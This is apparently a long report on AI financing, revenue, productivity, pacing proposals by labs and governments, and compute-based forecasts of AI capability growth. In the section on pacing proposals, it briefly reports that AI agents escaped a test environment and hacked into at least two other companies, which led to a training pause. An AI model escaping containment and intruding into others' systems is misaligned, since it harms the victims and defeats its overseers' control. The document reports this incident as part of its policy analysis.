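By autumn, lenders had become reluctant to finance AI. Global sales of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026). About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data-centre campus came under stress, and the AI cloud company Firmus shelved its stock-market listing. Investors also sold the bonds of CoreWeave, which borrows to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out. The bonds' yield (the annual return to someone who buys at the current price) rose above 15%.

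The largest companies could still raise money. In the last week of October, SpaceX, which owns xAI, closed $40 billion of debt financing and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds. The combined $65 billion is nearly three times September's total for all AI-related debt, although SpaceX may not spend all of its $40 billion on AI. Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares.

Conditions then worsened again. On 5 November, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion of market value. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) quotes sources saying that some lenders had become reluctant to finance even deals backed by Google or Anthropic. Nebius, another company that rents out AI chips, abandoned a planned bond sale and instead took a $3.5 billion loan secured on its assets. Over the year, the extra interest that investors demand on the largest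 data-centre builders' ten-year debt had risen by about half a percentage point, compared with a fifth of a point for strong industrial companies outside AI.

At the end of November, CoreWeave's bonds still yielded about 15%, and insuring them against default cost about 12% of their value a year. Tighter credit has therefore raised costs sharply for weak borrowers but barely for strong ones. That may change soon, because Goldman Sachs expects the largest builders to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026.

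High interest rates matter less than one might expect, because chips wear out or become obsolete so quickly that repaying the loan costs more than the interest. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in equal instalments over their working life:

| Interest rate | Annual payment if chips last four years | Annual payment if chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% (CoreWeave's rate when it issued the bonds) | $313 million | $227 million |
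| 15% | $350 million | $264 million |

Two more years of use would save the company more than the higher rate costs it. Google assumes that its servers will last six years, whereas Wachter and Wachter assumed about four. If four years is right, companies that assume six are less profitable than they appear.

### Revenue

Demand for AI is growing quickly. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

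Anthropic's revenue rose nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, and Mills reports that its free cash flow turned positive. Ma dates positive cash flow to the first half of the year, perhaps because the two reports use different measures. Either way, a leading developer can, for now, cover its costs without new investment. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion the year before, but the company was still losing money.

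Some of this revenue comes from the same companies that are paying for the boom. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it on renting that company's computers, cloud revenue rises by $10 billion without any outside customer paying. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes it hard to tell how much demand there really is. It also says that share prices depend on very ambitious expectations of AI companies' earnings.

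Revenue would have to grow much further to justify the planned spending. In Wachter and Wachter's model, each dollar of AI capital has to bring in about 40 cents a year after running costs. If companies invested $1 trillion every year and a quarter of their equipment wore out annually, their stock of AI capital would settle at $4 trillion and need to bring in about $1.6 trillion a year, roughly 3% of what all the world's workers earn. AI that could do a modest share of office work would be worth that much, but today's AI companies earn far less.

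The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and to earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue over the same period, according to Mills. Comparing the two figures somewhat understates the return on this spending, because equipment bought in 2029 or 2030 will earn most of its revenue after 2030. But the comparison also leaves out other costs that providers must pay from that revenue, such as electricity and staff.

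### Productivity

Customers will eventually stop paying for AI if it doesn't make them more productive, and the evidence that it does is weaker than the evidence of revenue. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had risen 2.1% in a year, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Carollo and colleagues think the earlier pickup in productivity began too soon for generative AI to explain most of it. They found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

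Economists disagree about AI's effect on productivity so far. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports estimates by Furman and by Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD. Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Mihov finds that total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and equipment produces, has been falling in 2026. Heavy spending on data centres that have yet to earn much would lower this measure, so Mihov's result is compatible with large gains later.

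Even in programming, where AI has advanced fastest, much of the gain does not reach customers. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A 30% gain could still justify the cost. If a programmer costs $150,000 a year, 30% more useful output is worth up to $45,000, far more than most companies pay for a programmer's AI tools. But if nobody wants the extra software, the gain is worth much less.

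Furman says that some companies have hired people to work out how to use AI and have become less productive for now, most have not adopted it on any scale, and perhaps a tenth already benefit considerably. He expects the others to catch up, but Ioannis Antonoglou, co-founder of the developer Reflection AI, told the news site Semafor that businesses might need one or two decades to redesign their operations around AI. Chips bought in 2026 will be obsolete long before then, so investors would have to replace them several times while they waited.

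### If the money ran out

The five largest spenders on AI borrow about a third of what they invest. If lenders refused to provide any new money for AI and these companies cut capital expenditure by the same amount, it would fall from about $800 billion a year to about $530 billion, which is still more than they spent in 2025. They could reduce the cut by paying smaller dividends or buying back fewer shares. A debt crisis alone would therefore set their investment back by about a year.

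Companies that rent out chips would suffer far more, because they depend on loans to expand and often to refinance existing debt. Gartner expects more than 80% of them to lose their independence by 2030, even without a crash. Unprofitable AI developers would also need new investors or a buyer.

Profits could fall as well. Some cloud customers pay with investors' money, and the advertising that funds much of Alphabet's and Meta's spending tends to shrink in a recession. Growth in Google's search revenue had already slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. If profits and borrowing fell together, investment would drop well below $530 billion, though the companies would still have to honour many of their contracts.

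Projects with a lot of debt would fail first. If Hyperion's assets lost 10% of their value, its owners would lose their entire $3 billion stake, and lenders would bear any further loss. Chipmakers are exposed too, because they often guarantee the resale value of chips that secure loans, according to the Federal Reserve report described in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). Nvidia's largest single guarantee, for a campus in Ohio, could cost it up to $105 billion if a tenant became insolvent or stopped paying. Chipmakers would have to pay out on such guarantees just as customers were cancelling orders for new chips.

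Furman doubts that the losses would cause a crisis like that of 2008. Before that crisis, firms held risky mortgages with 30 to 40 times as much debt as their own capital and financed them with overnight loans. The funds that now make many private loans have about one dollar of debt per dollar of capital, and they don't have to repay it at such short notice. He also finds it reassuring that lenders are nervous, since crises tend to start with assets that everyone considers safe. But the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that a sell-off could become more severe because nobody knows exactly who would bear the losses. Some AI projects are also much more fragile than the funds Furman describes. Hyperion, for example, has nine dollars of debt per dollar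 of its owners' money.

The wider US economy would probably cope if the data-centre boom ended. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that losing the boom and the related stock-market gains would cut US growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. The effect is small because about three-quarters of the boom's US spending goes on imports. Much of the damage would therefore fall on chipmakers in Asia, which might postpone the new factories that a later recovery would need. The model assumes that a bust has the opposite effects of a boom and doesn't include a banking panic, so the half-point estimate is closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

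### What would survive a crash

A crash would leave the existing chips and data centres in place. If a quarter of this computing capacity wore out each year and nobody replaced it, 56% would remain after two years and 32% after four. Better algorithms could more than make up for this at first. If algorithmic efficiency tripled again in the first year after new investment stopped, effective compute would still more than double. Efficiency would then rise more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and probably fewer colleagues.

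Bankruptcies could help companies that enter the field later. After the telecoms crash of 2001, a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, whose fibre-optic network had cost billions of dollars to build. Cheap fibre later helped make services like online video affordable. A buyer of failed data centres would get less for its money, because chips don't last as long as fibre. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. The buildings and power supply, worth roughly $14 billion, can last for decades. A company that bought them at half price would save about $7 billion, or 17% of the cost of a new campus, and might also avoid years of waiting for a grid connection.

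Cheap second-hand chips would be especially useful to researchers, who can often run experiments on older hardware. But they would also compete with new chips. If companies could rent computing capacity for less than it costs to build, they would have no reason to order more until the surplus chips wore out, which would probably take a few years. Progress that depends on larger training runs could stall for that long.

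A milder shortage of capital might even prolong the boom. Ed Yardeni, a market strategist quoted by Ma, thinks scarcer capital will make companies choose projects more carefully and so reduce the risk of overbuilding. That is plausible as long as the strongest companies can still raise money.

### Paying for slow progress

Almost all this money has gone into AI while models were improving rapidly. It shows that companies will spend enormous sums when progress is fast, which is when their commitment is least tested. The continued-effort argument depends on companies continuing to spend after several years in which new models were only slightly better.

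In October, Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever, falling almost 13%, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Investors were worried about its search business and negative cash flow. Alphabet kept to its spending plan, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, answered similar worries with "We can fund this plan". This is a little evidence that large companies can ignore unhappy shareholders for a while. But General Motors also insisted that it was committed to driverless cars before abruptly abandoning them.

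Revenue might keep growing even if models stopped improving. Furman argues that businesses use only a small part of what existing models can do, so AI companies could find new customers for years. Income from those customers could keep the largest companies in business during a slowdown that would ruin a company without a product to sell.

Continued capital expenditure wouldn't necessarily pay for research. It covers the chips that serve customers as well as those that researchers use, and the published totals don't separate the two. During a long slowdown, a company could keep building data centres for its existing AI while cutting research into better systems. Its capital expenditure would stay high even as it did less of the research that the argument from economic pressure depends on.

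If the best models stopped improving, competition could either reduce spending on research or help sustain it. Cheaper models would catch up, and prices and profits would fall, leaving less money for research. Mills reports that some businesses are already switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But a company that pulled ahead again would gain a great deal, which might persuade the richest companies to keep trying. The accounts for 2026 can't show which effect would be stronger, because companies spending on this scale have not yet gone through even one year of clearly disappointing progress.

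## Deliberate restraint by governments and companies

Companies might also stop while they can still afford to continue, because they or their governments decide that AI is too dangerous. Proponents of the continued-effort argument usually reply that nobody gives up such a large prize for long. But people have abandoned or delayed many valuable technologies, so whether this reply holds depends on how AI differs from them.

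### Valuable technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She lists valuable technologies that she thinks have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and a great deal of medical research. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think, and that even minor obstacles can be enough to resist them. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

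Grace doesn't estimate how much profit people gave up in these cases. If it was small, the cases are weak evidence that people would give up an enormous profit.

One of her examples is a vaccine against strep A, the bacterium that causes strep throat and can lead to rheumatic heart disease. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year. The ban followed a small 1960s trial, after which several vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, the illness doctors had hoped to prevent.

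The ban may have led to a huge number of deaths, but the forgone profit was probably modest, because most of the deaths were in poor countries and cheap penicillin cures the throat infection. Pfoh and colleagues estimated in 2008 that strep throat in American children cost $224–539 million a year, including the time their parents took off work. A vaccine priced to capture that entire sum would have earned less than a tenth of the roughly $6 billion a year that Pfizer gets from its pneumococcal vaccines, though sales to adults and to other countries would have added some revenue. The ban was also not the only obstacle, since no company had brought a strep A vaccine to market nearly two decades after the FDA lifted it.

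Germany gave up much more when it abandoned nuclear power. Its 17 reactors produced about 140 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2010. If that electricity sold at the wholesale price of about €45 per megawatt-hour and running costs were €20, it earned about €3.5 billion a year, before taxes and construction costs. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government ordered all the reactors to close by the end of 2022. Gas prices later soared, and electricity averaged about €235 per megawatt-hour in 2022. At that price, the same output would have earned about €30 billion, although so much extra electricity would have lowered the price. The government kept the last three reactors open for only three and a half months past the deadline.

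Germany therefore maintained its restraint on nuclear power even when this became much more expensive. Other countries continued to use nuclear power. France kept its reactors and China built dozens, but world nuclear output was about the same in 2024 as in 2006.

AI may be worth far more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. That figure is a sales pitch, but if the market existed and only a tenth of it were profit, the profit would be worth nearly a hundred times as much each year as German nuclear power at 2022 prices. The strep vaccine and German nuclear power show that people can refuse millions or billions of dollars, but not whether they would refuse trillions.

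Grace also argues that developers have no economic reason to build an AI system that would probably destroy them, no matter how large the market is or how much the system could produce. This is correct, but a developer who thinks the risk is small, or that a rival will take it anyway, still has an incentive to continue.

### How competition erodes restraint

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe described a mechanism that works against restraint, which he called military–economic adaptationism. When a technology makes states or companies more powerful, those that adopt it gain an advantage over those that refuse. The others must then adopt it too or lose markets, influence or wars. Over time, competition pushes societies towards powerful technologies, even if most people would have preferred to do without them.

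How quickly this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, both growing at 2% a year. If a technology raises one country's growth to 5%, its economy will be twice as large as the other's after about 24 years. If it raises growth to 30%, as some economists think full automation could, this takes less than three years. A country that refused transformative AI might therefore have much less time to reconsider than one that refused nuclear power.

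The mechanism works only if the technology brings power over rivals soon enough to affect the competition. Editing the genes of human embryos doesn't yet meet this condition, since any advantage would take decades to appear. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued such editing, even without an explicit agreement, and that China imprisoned a scientist who used it on babies.

Those who refuse the technology must also face rivals who use it. In the 17th century, Japan's rulers tightly restricted the making of firearms. They could keep the restrictions for about two hundred years because they had ended the country's civil wars and largely closed it to foreigners. The policy ended soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

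Finally, the competitors must be unable to agree on restraint and enforce it. Many countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, partly because of a treaty, inspections and the protection of nuclear-armed allies. Grace cites this as evidence that the world can coordinate.

Dafoe also argued that individual choices can decide what happens in one company or one decade, while competitive pressure is easier to see across many societies and long periods. His mechanism therefore supports the undated version of the continued-effort argument better than it supports a forecast for a particular year.

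AI clearly brings economic and military power, and companies in at least two rival countries can develop it. Whether competition will weaken restraint depends mostly on whether those companies and their governments can coordinate.

### Proposals to pace AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories explained that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This is the mechanism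 Dafoe describes, and the signatories experience it firsthand.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. By one count that Mowshowitz cites, about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed by that evening, as had a much larger share of their senior researchers.

Companies sometimes stop work on their own. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. A pause is easier to justify to investors after an accident than before one, but this one shows that competition doesn't rule out every interruption.

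In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly, but said that "progress will still seem fast". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed at which AI improves itself. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

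Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Investors did not seem alarmed, as the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

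Waiting to use a new model delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.8 times as fast as the last one did, which is the speed-up METR found between two Claude models on a single task. In a 90-day wait, researchers would then do work that would take 50 days with the new model, so the wait delays them by 40 days. A 14-day wait delays them by about six days.

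Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop rather than just slow down. For the sake of argument, he assumes there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. With the same 1.8-fold speed-up, six waits of 14 days would delay the last generation by about five weeks, and six waits of 90 days by about eight months.

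On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve, and companies would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but that they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

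Even a permanent limit of this kind might not prevent transformative AI, since AI could pass Karnofsky's test without being much more capable than people. The companies also disagree about how to measure the limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

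### Political resistance

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Karpf makes a related point from the opposite political direction. He welcomes regulation but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and he notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

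A leading company could benefit from rules that are harder for new competitors to meet, and those rules could still slow AI. If the largest companies profited from a limit on the pace of development, they would have a reason to defend it, and it might last longer than one that only cost them money. The greater danger for a policy of restraint is that companies would accept only limits that barely affect their plans.

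Sacks doesn't object to companies slowing down on their own. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told them in September to go ahead, and argued for disciplining them through product liability instead of a system of government approval. The July signatories had already explained why companies would find it difficult to slow down on their own. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's second set of proposals was also poorly received outside Anthropic.

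States may act first. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026 but not yet passed, would cap the share of computing capacity that the largest developers can use for research on their most advanced AI. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI development (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). If compute were the only input to research and returns to it were constant, a cap that halved research compute would initially halve the rate of algorithmic progress.

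### The United States and China

American companies can slow down together without falling behind Chinese developers only if they are already ahead. If their lead is six months, the eight-month delay from six 90-day waits would erase it. Amodei therefore wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety but keep its controls on chip exports. The controls may preserve some of the lead, but they also give China less reason to trust an American proposal to slow down.

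After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

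None of this limits the speed of AI development. A channel for reporting incidents could help build trust, but an agreement on pace would also need a way to detect cheating. Large data centres and advanced chips are easier to monitor than most technologies because few companies can make the chips. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a better algorithm.

### Pacing and a lasting halt

Pacing is a deliberate slowdown in AI progress. It can make a forecast of transformative AI by a particular date wrong, but it doesn't refute the continued-effort argument if that argument gives no date, because research continues. Only a lasting halt in every country able to build transformative AI would refute it.

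In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for such a halt. He wants governments to keep companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, mainly by setting hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI systems. Governments could enforce the caps through security features in the chips. He points out that countries already limit nuclear technology, space weapons and the genetic engineering of humans.

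A fixed cap on training compute would become weaker every year if algorithms kept improving. Genewein and colleagues expect costs to fall fourfold a year. At that rate, a forbidden system that costs $1 billion to build today would cost about $1 million in five years, and thousands of organisations could afford to build it. If a halt also ended algorithmic progress and only chips improved, by about 1.4-fold a year, the same fall would take about 20 years. A lasting halt would therefore have to restrain research as well as large training runs, and governments would have to tighten the caps as chips improved. Chalmers doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely, and these falling costs are a good reason to share his doubt.

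Even Aguirre would lift his proposed halt once people had the scientific understanding and the institutions to build more powerful systems safely. He would also encourage capable AI tools that remain under human control, which might speed up science and the economy enough to be transformative without replacing most workers. Still, the halt could become permanent if nobody ever showed that more autonomous AI was safe and governments kept enforcing the limits.

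### Local opposition to data centres

Local residents have already stopped some planned data centres. They usually object to higher electricity bills, noise, water use or the loss of farmland, and many would object just as strongly to a data centre that had nothing to do with AI.

Local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American data center projects between late March and June 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such opposition. Its first report found $64 billion over a longer period. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. The cancelled projects would have used about 4.7 GW of power, more than four times the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site when it was the largest known.

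These totals overstate the loss of computing capacity. They include projects that developers may later revive or move, and some that might never have found customers or financing. Opponents also tend to block a project before the developer has bought its chips, which make up most of the cost and can go to another site.

Delay is expensive if it comes after the buildings and power supply are finished. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, these cost roughly $14 billion for a 1 GW campus. If they stood unused for a year, investors who required a 15% return would lose about $2 billion, or 5% of the cost of the whole campus. That would hardly deter a company that expected AI to be transformative, though it could ruin a heavily indebted developer.

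Local restraint could have more effect if it spread faster than developers could find new sites. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres. This would leave developers no new sites in the United States, but they could still build abroad or install better chips in existing buildings. A moratorium could last for decades, as the ban on supersonic flight over land did, if few voters wanted what it prevented, but more than a billion people already use AI.

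## Forecasts of a slowdown and its length

Scarce chips, reluctant lenders and deliberate restraint could each slow the growth of compute. How far that would delay transformative AI depends on how closely AI's abilities follow compute, which Whitfill and colleagues have tried to measure. In their model, some milestones arrive four to seven years later if OpenAI spends what it projected in 2025. But time horizons have since grown much faster than the model implies. Forecasts based on judgement range from before 2030 to 2050.

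### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues link time horizons to compute in four steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute.
2. Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments. After a short adjustment, it grows at *l*/*b* times the growth rate of experimental compute.
3. Training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, so both grow as fast as the total.
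4. Time horizons and research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that can happen only if each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, *s*, whatever level AI has reached.

Together these give:

growth rate of time horizon = s (1 + l/b) × growth rate of research compute

If the growth rate of compute halves, from two doublings a year to one, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. Whitfill and colleagues put *s* at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. In a side calculation, they take *l*/*b* as 0.95. With these values, the time horizon doubles about every seven months if research compute doubles twice a year, which matches the record from 2019 to 2025. If compute doubled only once a year, the time horizon would take about 14 months to double.

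Whitfill and colleagues checked the fourth step by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. A single value of *s* fitted the 30 data points well, with an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest ones with too little. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949. The researchers don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and they inferred many of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

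The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Compared with the old trend, this would delay AI reaching a 50% success rate on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, and an 80% success rate by seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because they are further away when it starts. If growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away takes three years, a delay of two, and one that was three years away takes nine, a delay of six. AI always reaches 80% reliability on tasks of a given length after it reaches 50%, so the slowdown delays the 80% milestone more.

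Including the number of researchers in the forecasting model changes the result little. If growth in compute halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns matter more. If the slight flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models is real, the slowdown delays AI that can complete week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

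Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits algorithmic progress, so their model excludes runaway growth from software alone. They say their forecast would stop applying once such growth began.

### The newest time horizons

AI models became able to complete week-long tasks earlier than both the old trend and the slowdown forecast implied. On the old trend, time horizons double every seven months and reach a month in 2029. A month of work is about four times as long as a week, or two doublings, so the trend would have reached week-long tasks in about 2028. The slowdown would have delayed this to about 2030. By November 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could already complete week-long tasks, and time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports. At that pace, models would be able to complete month-long tasks in mid-2027.

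This doesn't test the predicted slowdown, because growth in compute has hardly slowed yet. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI also expects its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster, about fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate.

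The newest results count against the proportional rule. If spending triples each year and compute per dollar rises 1.4-fold, compute grows about 4.2-fold, and the rule predicts that time horizons will grow 3.6-fold. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, which under the rule would require compute to grow more than 13-fold.

Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference, since developers increased it from a tiny share of their compute to a large one. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 as this one-time shift ended. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

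METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, although EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up research, an effect that Whitfill and colleagues excluded, and a compute slowdown might delay AI by less than they calculated.

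Some of the growth may come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could account for some of the fast growth in 2024, when leading models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, but not for growth since then.

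Measurements of long tasks are also less certain. When METR revised its tests in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the present pace, such an error would shift the date of a milestone by only about four months.

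Real work may lag much further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the benchmark's pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, so the lag may be getting longer.

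### Why the years to 2030 might be decisive

Some forecasters think transformative AI will probably either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer, because the inputs to AI research can't keep growing at their present rates. If OpenAI's spending on compute tripled every year, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 and about $4 trillion in 2030. If its staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, it would need ten times as many people every five years, while other companies competed for the same researchers. Chip factories and power supplies would also have to expand far faster than they ever have.

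A simple example shows why slower growth would matter. Suppose transformative AI requires somewhere between today's effective compute and 10 billion times as much, and each of the ten tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to be the one that suffices. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the cumulative chance of reaching transformative AI rises by 10 percentage points a year, to 40% after four years. If growth then falls to twofold a year, each tenfold step takes more than three years, and the cumulative chance rises by only about 3 points a year. The remaining six steps take about 20 years.

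In this example, transformative AI is far more likely to arrive in the next four years than in any later four, but it is still more likely to arrive after the slowdown than before it. "Decisive" is therefore too strong unless a forecaster has reason to think the required compute is close. The result also depends on AI not relieving the shortage itself, either by earning enough to pay for the next expansion or by doing the work of the missing researchers.

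The slow period could last for decades. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov estimates that cheaper chips alone would take until about 2050 to repeat the growth in training compute expected between 2022 and 2028. Nesov expects the second round of growth to achieve less than the first, because developers will already have used most of the available human text.

He makes the long delay depend on three conditions. AI must not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, reasoning training must not create sufficiently general new abilities, and models trained with the compute of 2030 must still lack crucial capabilities. The condition on reasoning training looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, since AI has moved from competition problems to research mathematics. The other two remain open. AI companies' revenue is growing quickly, but it is still far below what a $770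 billion training system would require.

How much a slowdown in 2029 would matter also depends on how far AI gets first. By Nesov's figures, compute would then grow 3.7 times more slowly. Suppose time horizons slow by the same factor, as the rule from Whitfill and colleagues implies, and a working year is 2,000 hours:

| Doubling time until the end of 2028 | Time horizon at the end of 2028 | Arrival of year-long tasks |
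|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 500 hours | 2033 |
| 3.6 months | About 5,300 hours | 2028 |

If the present pace continues for two more years, AI will complete year-long tasks before the slowdown begins. But a model that could complete them only half the time, and only when they have clear answers, might still not be transformative.

### The record of earlier warnings

Earlier forecasts of a slowdown have described the limits on inputs better than the results. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) examined the claim that compute for the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. They calculated that a model on this trend would cost about $450 million to train at the end of 2021 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would reach that level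 only 11 months later. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years.

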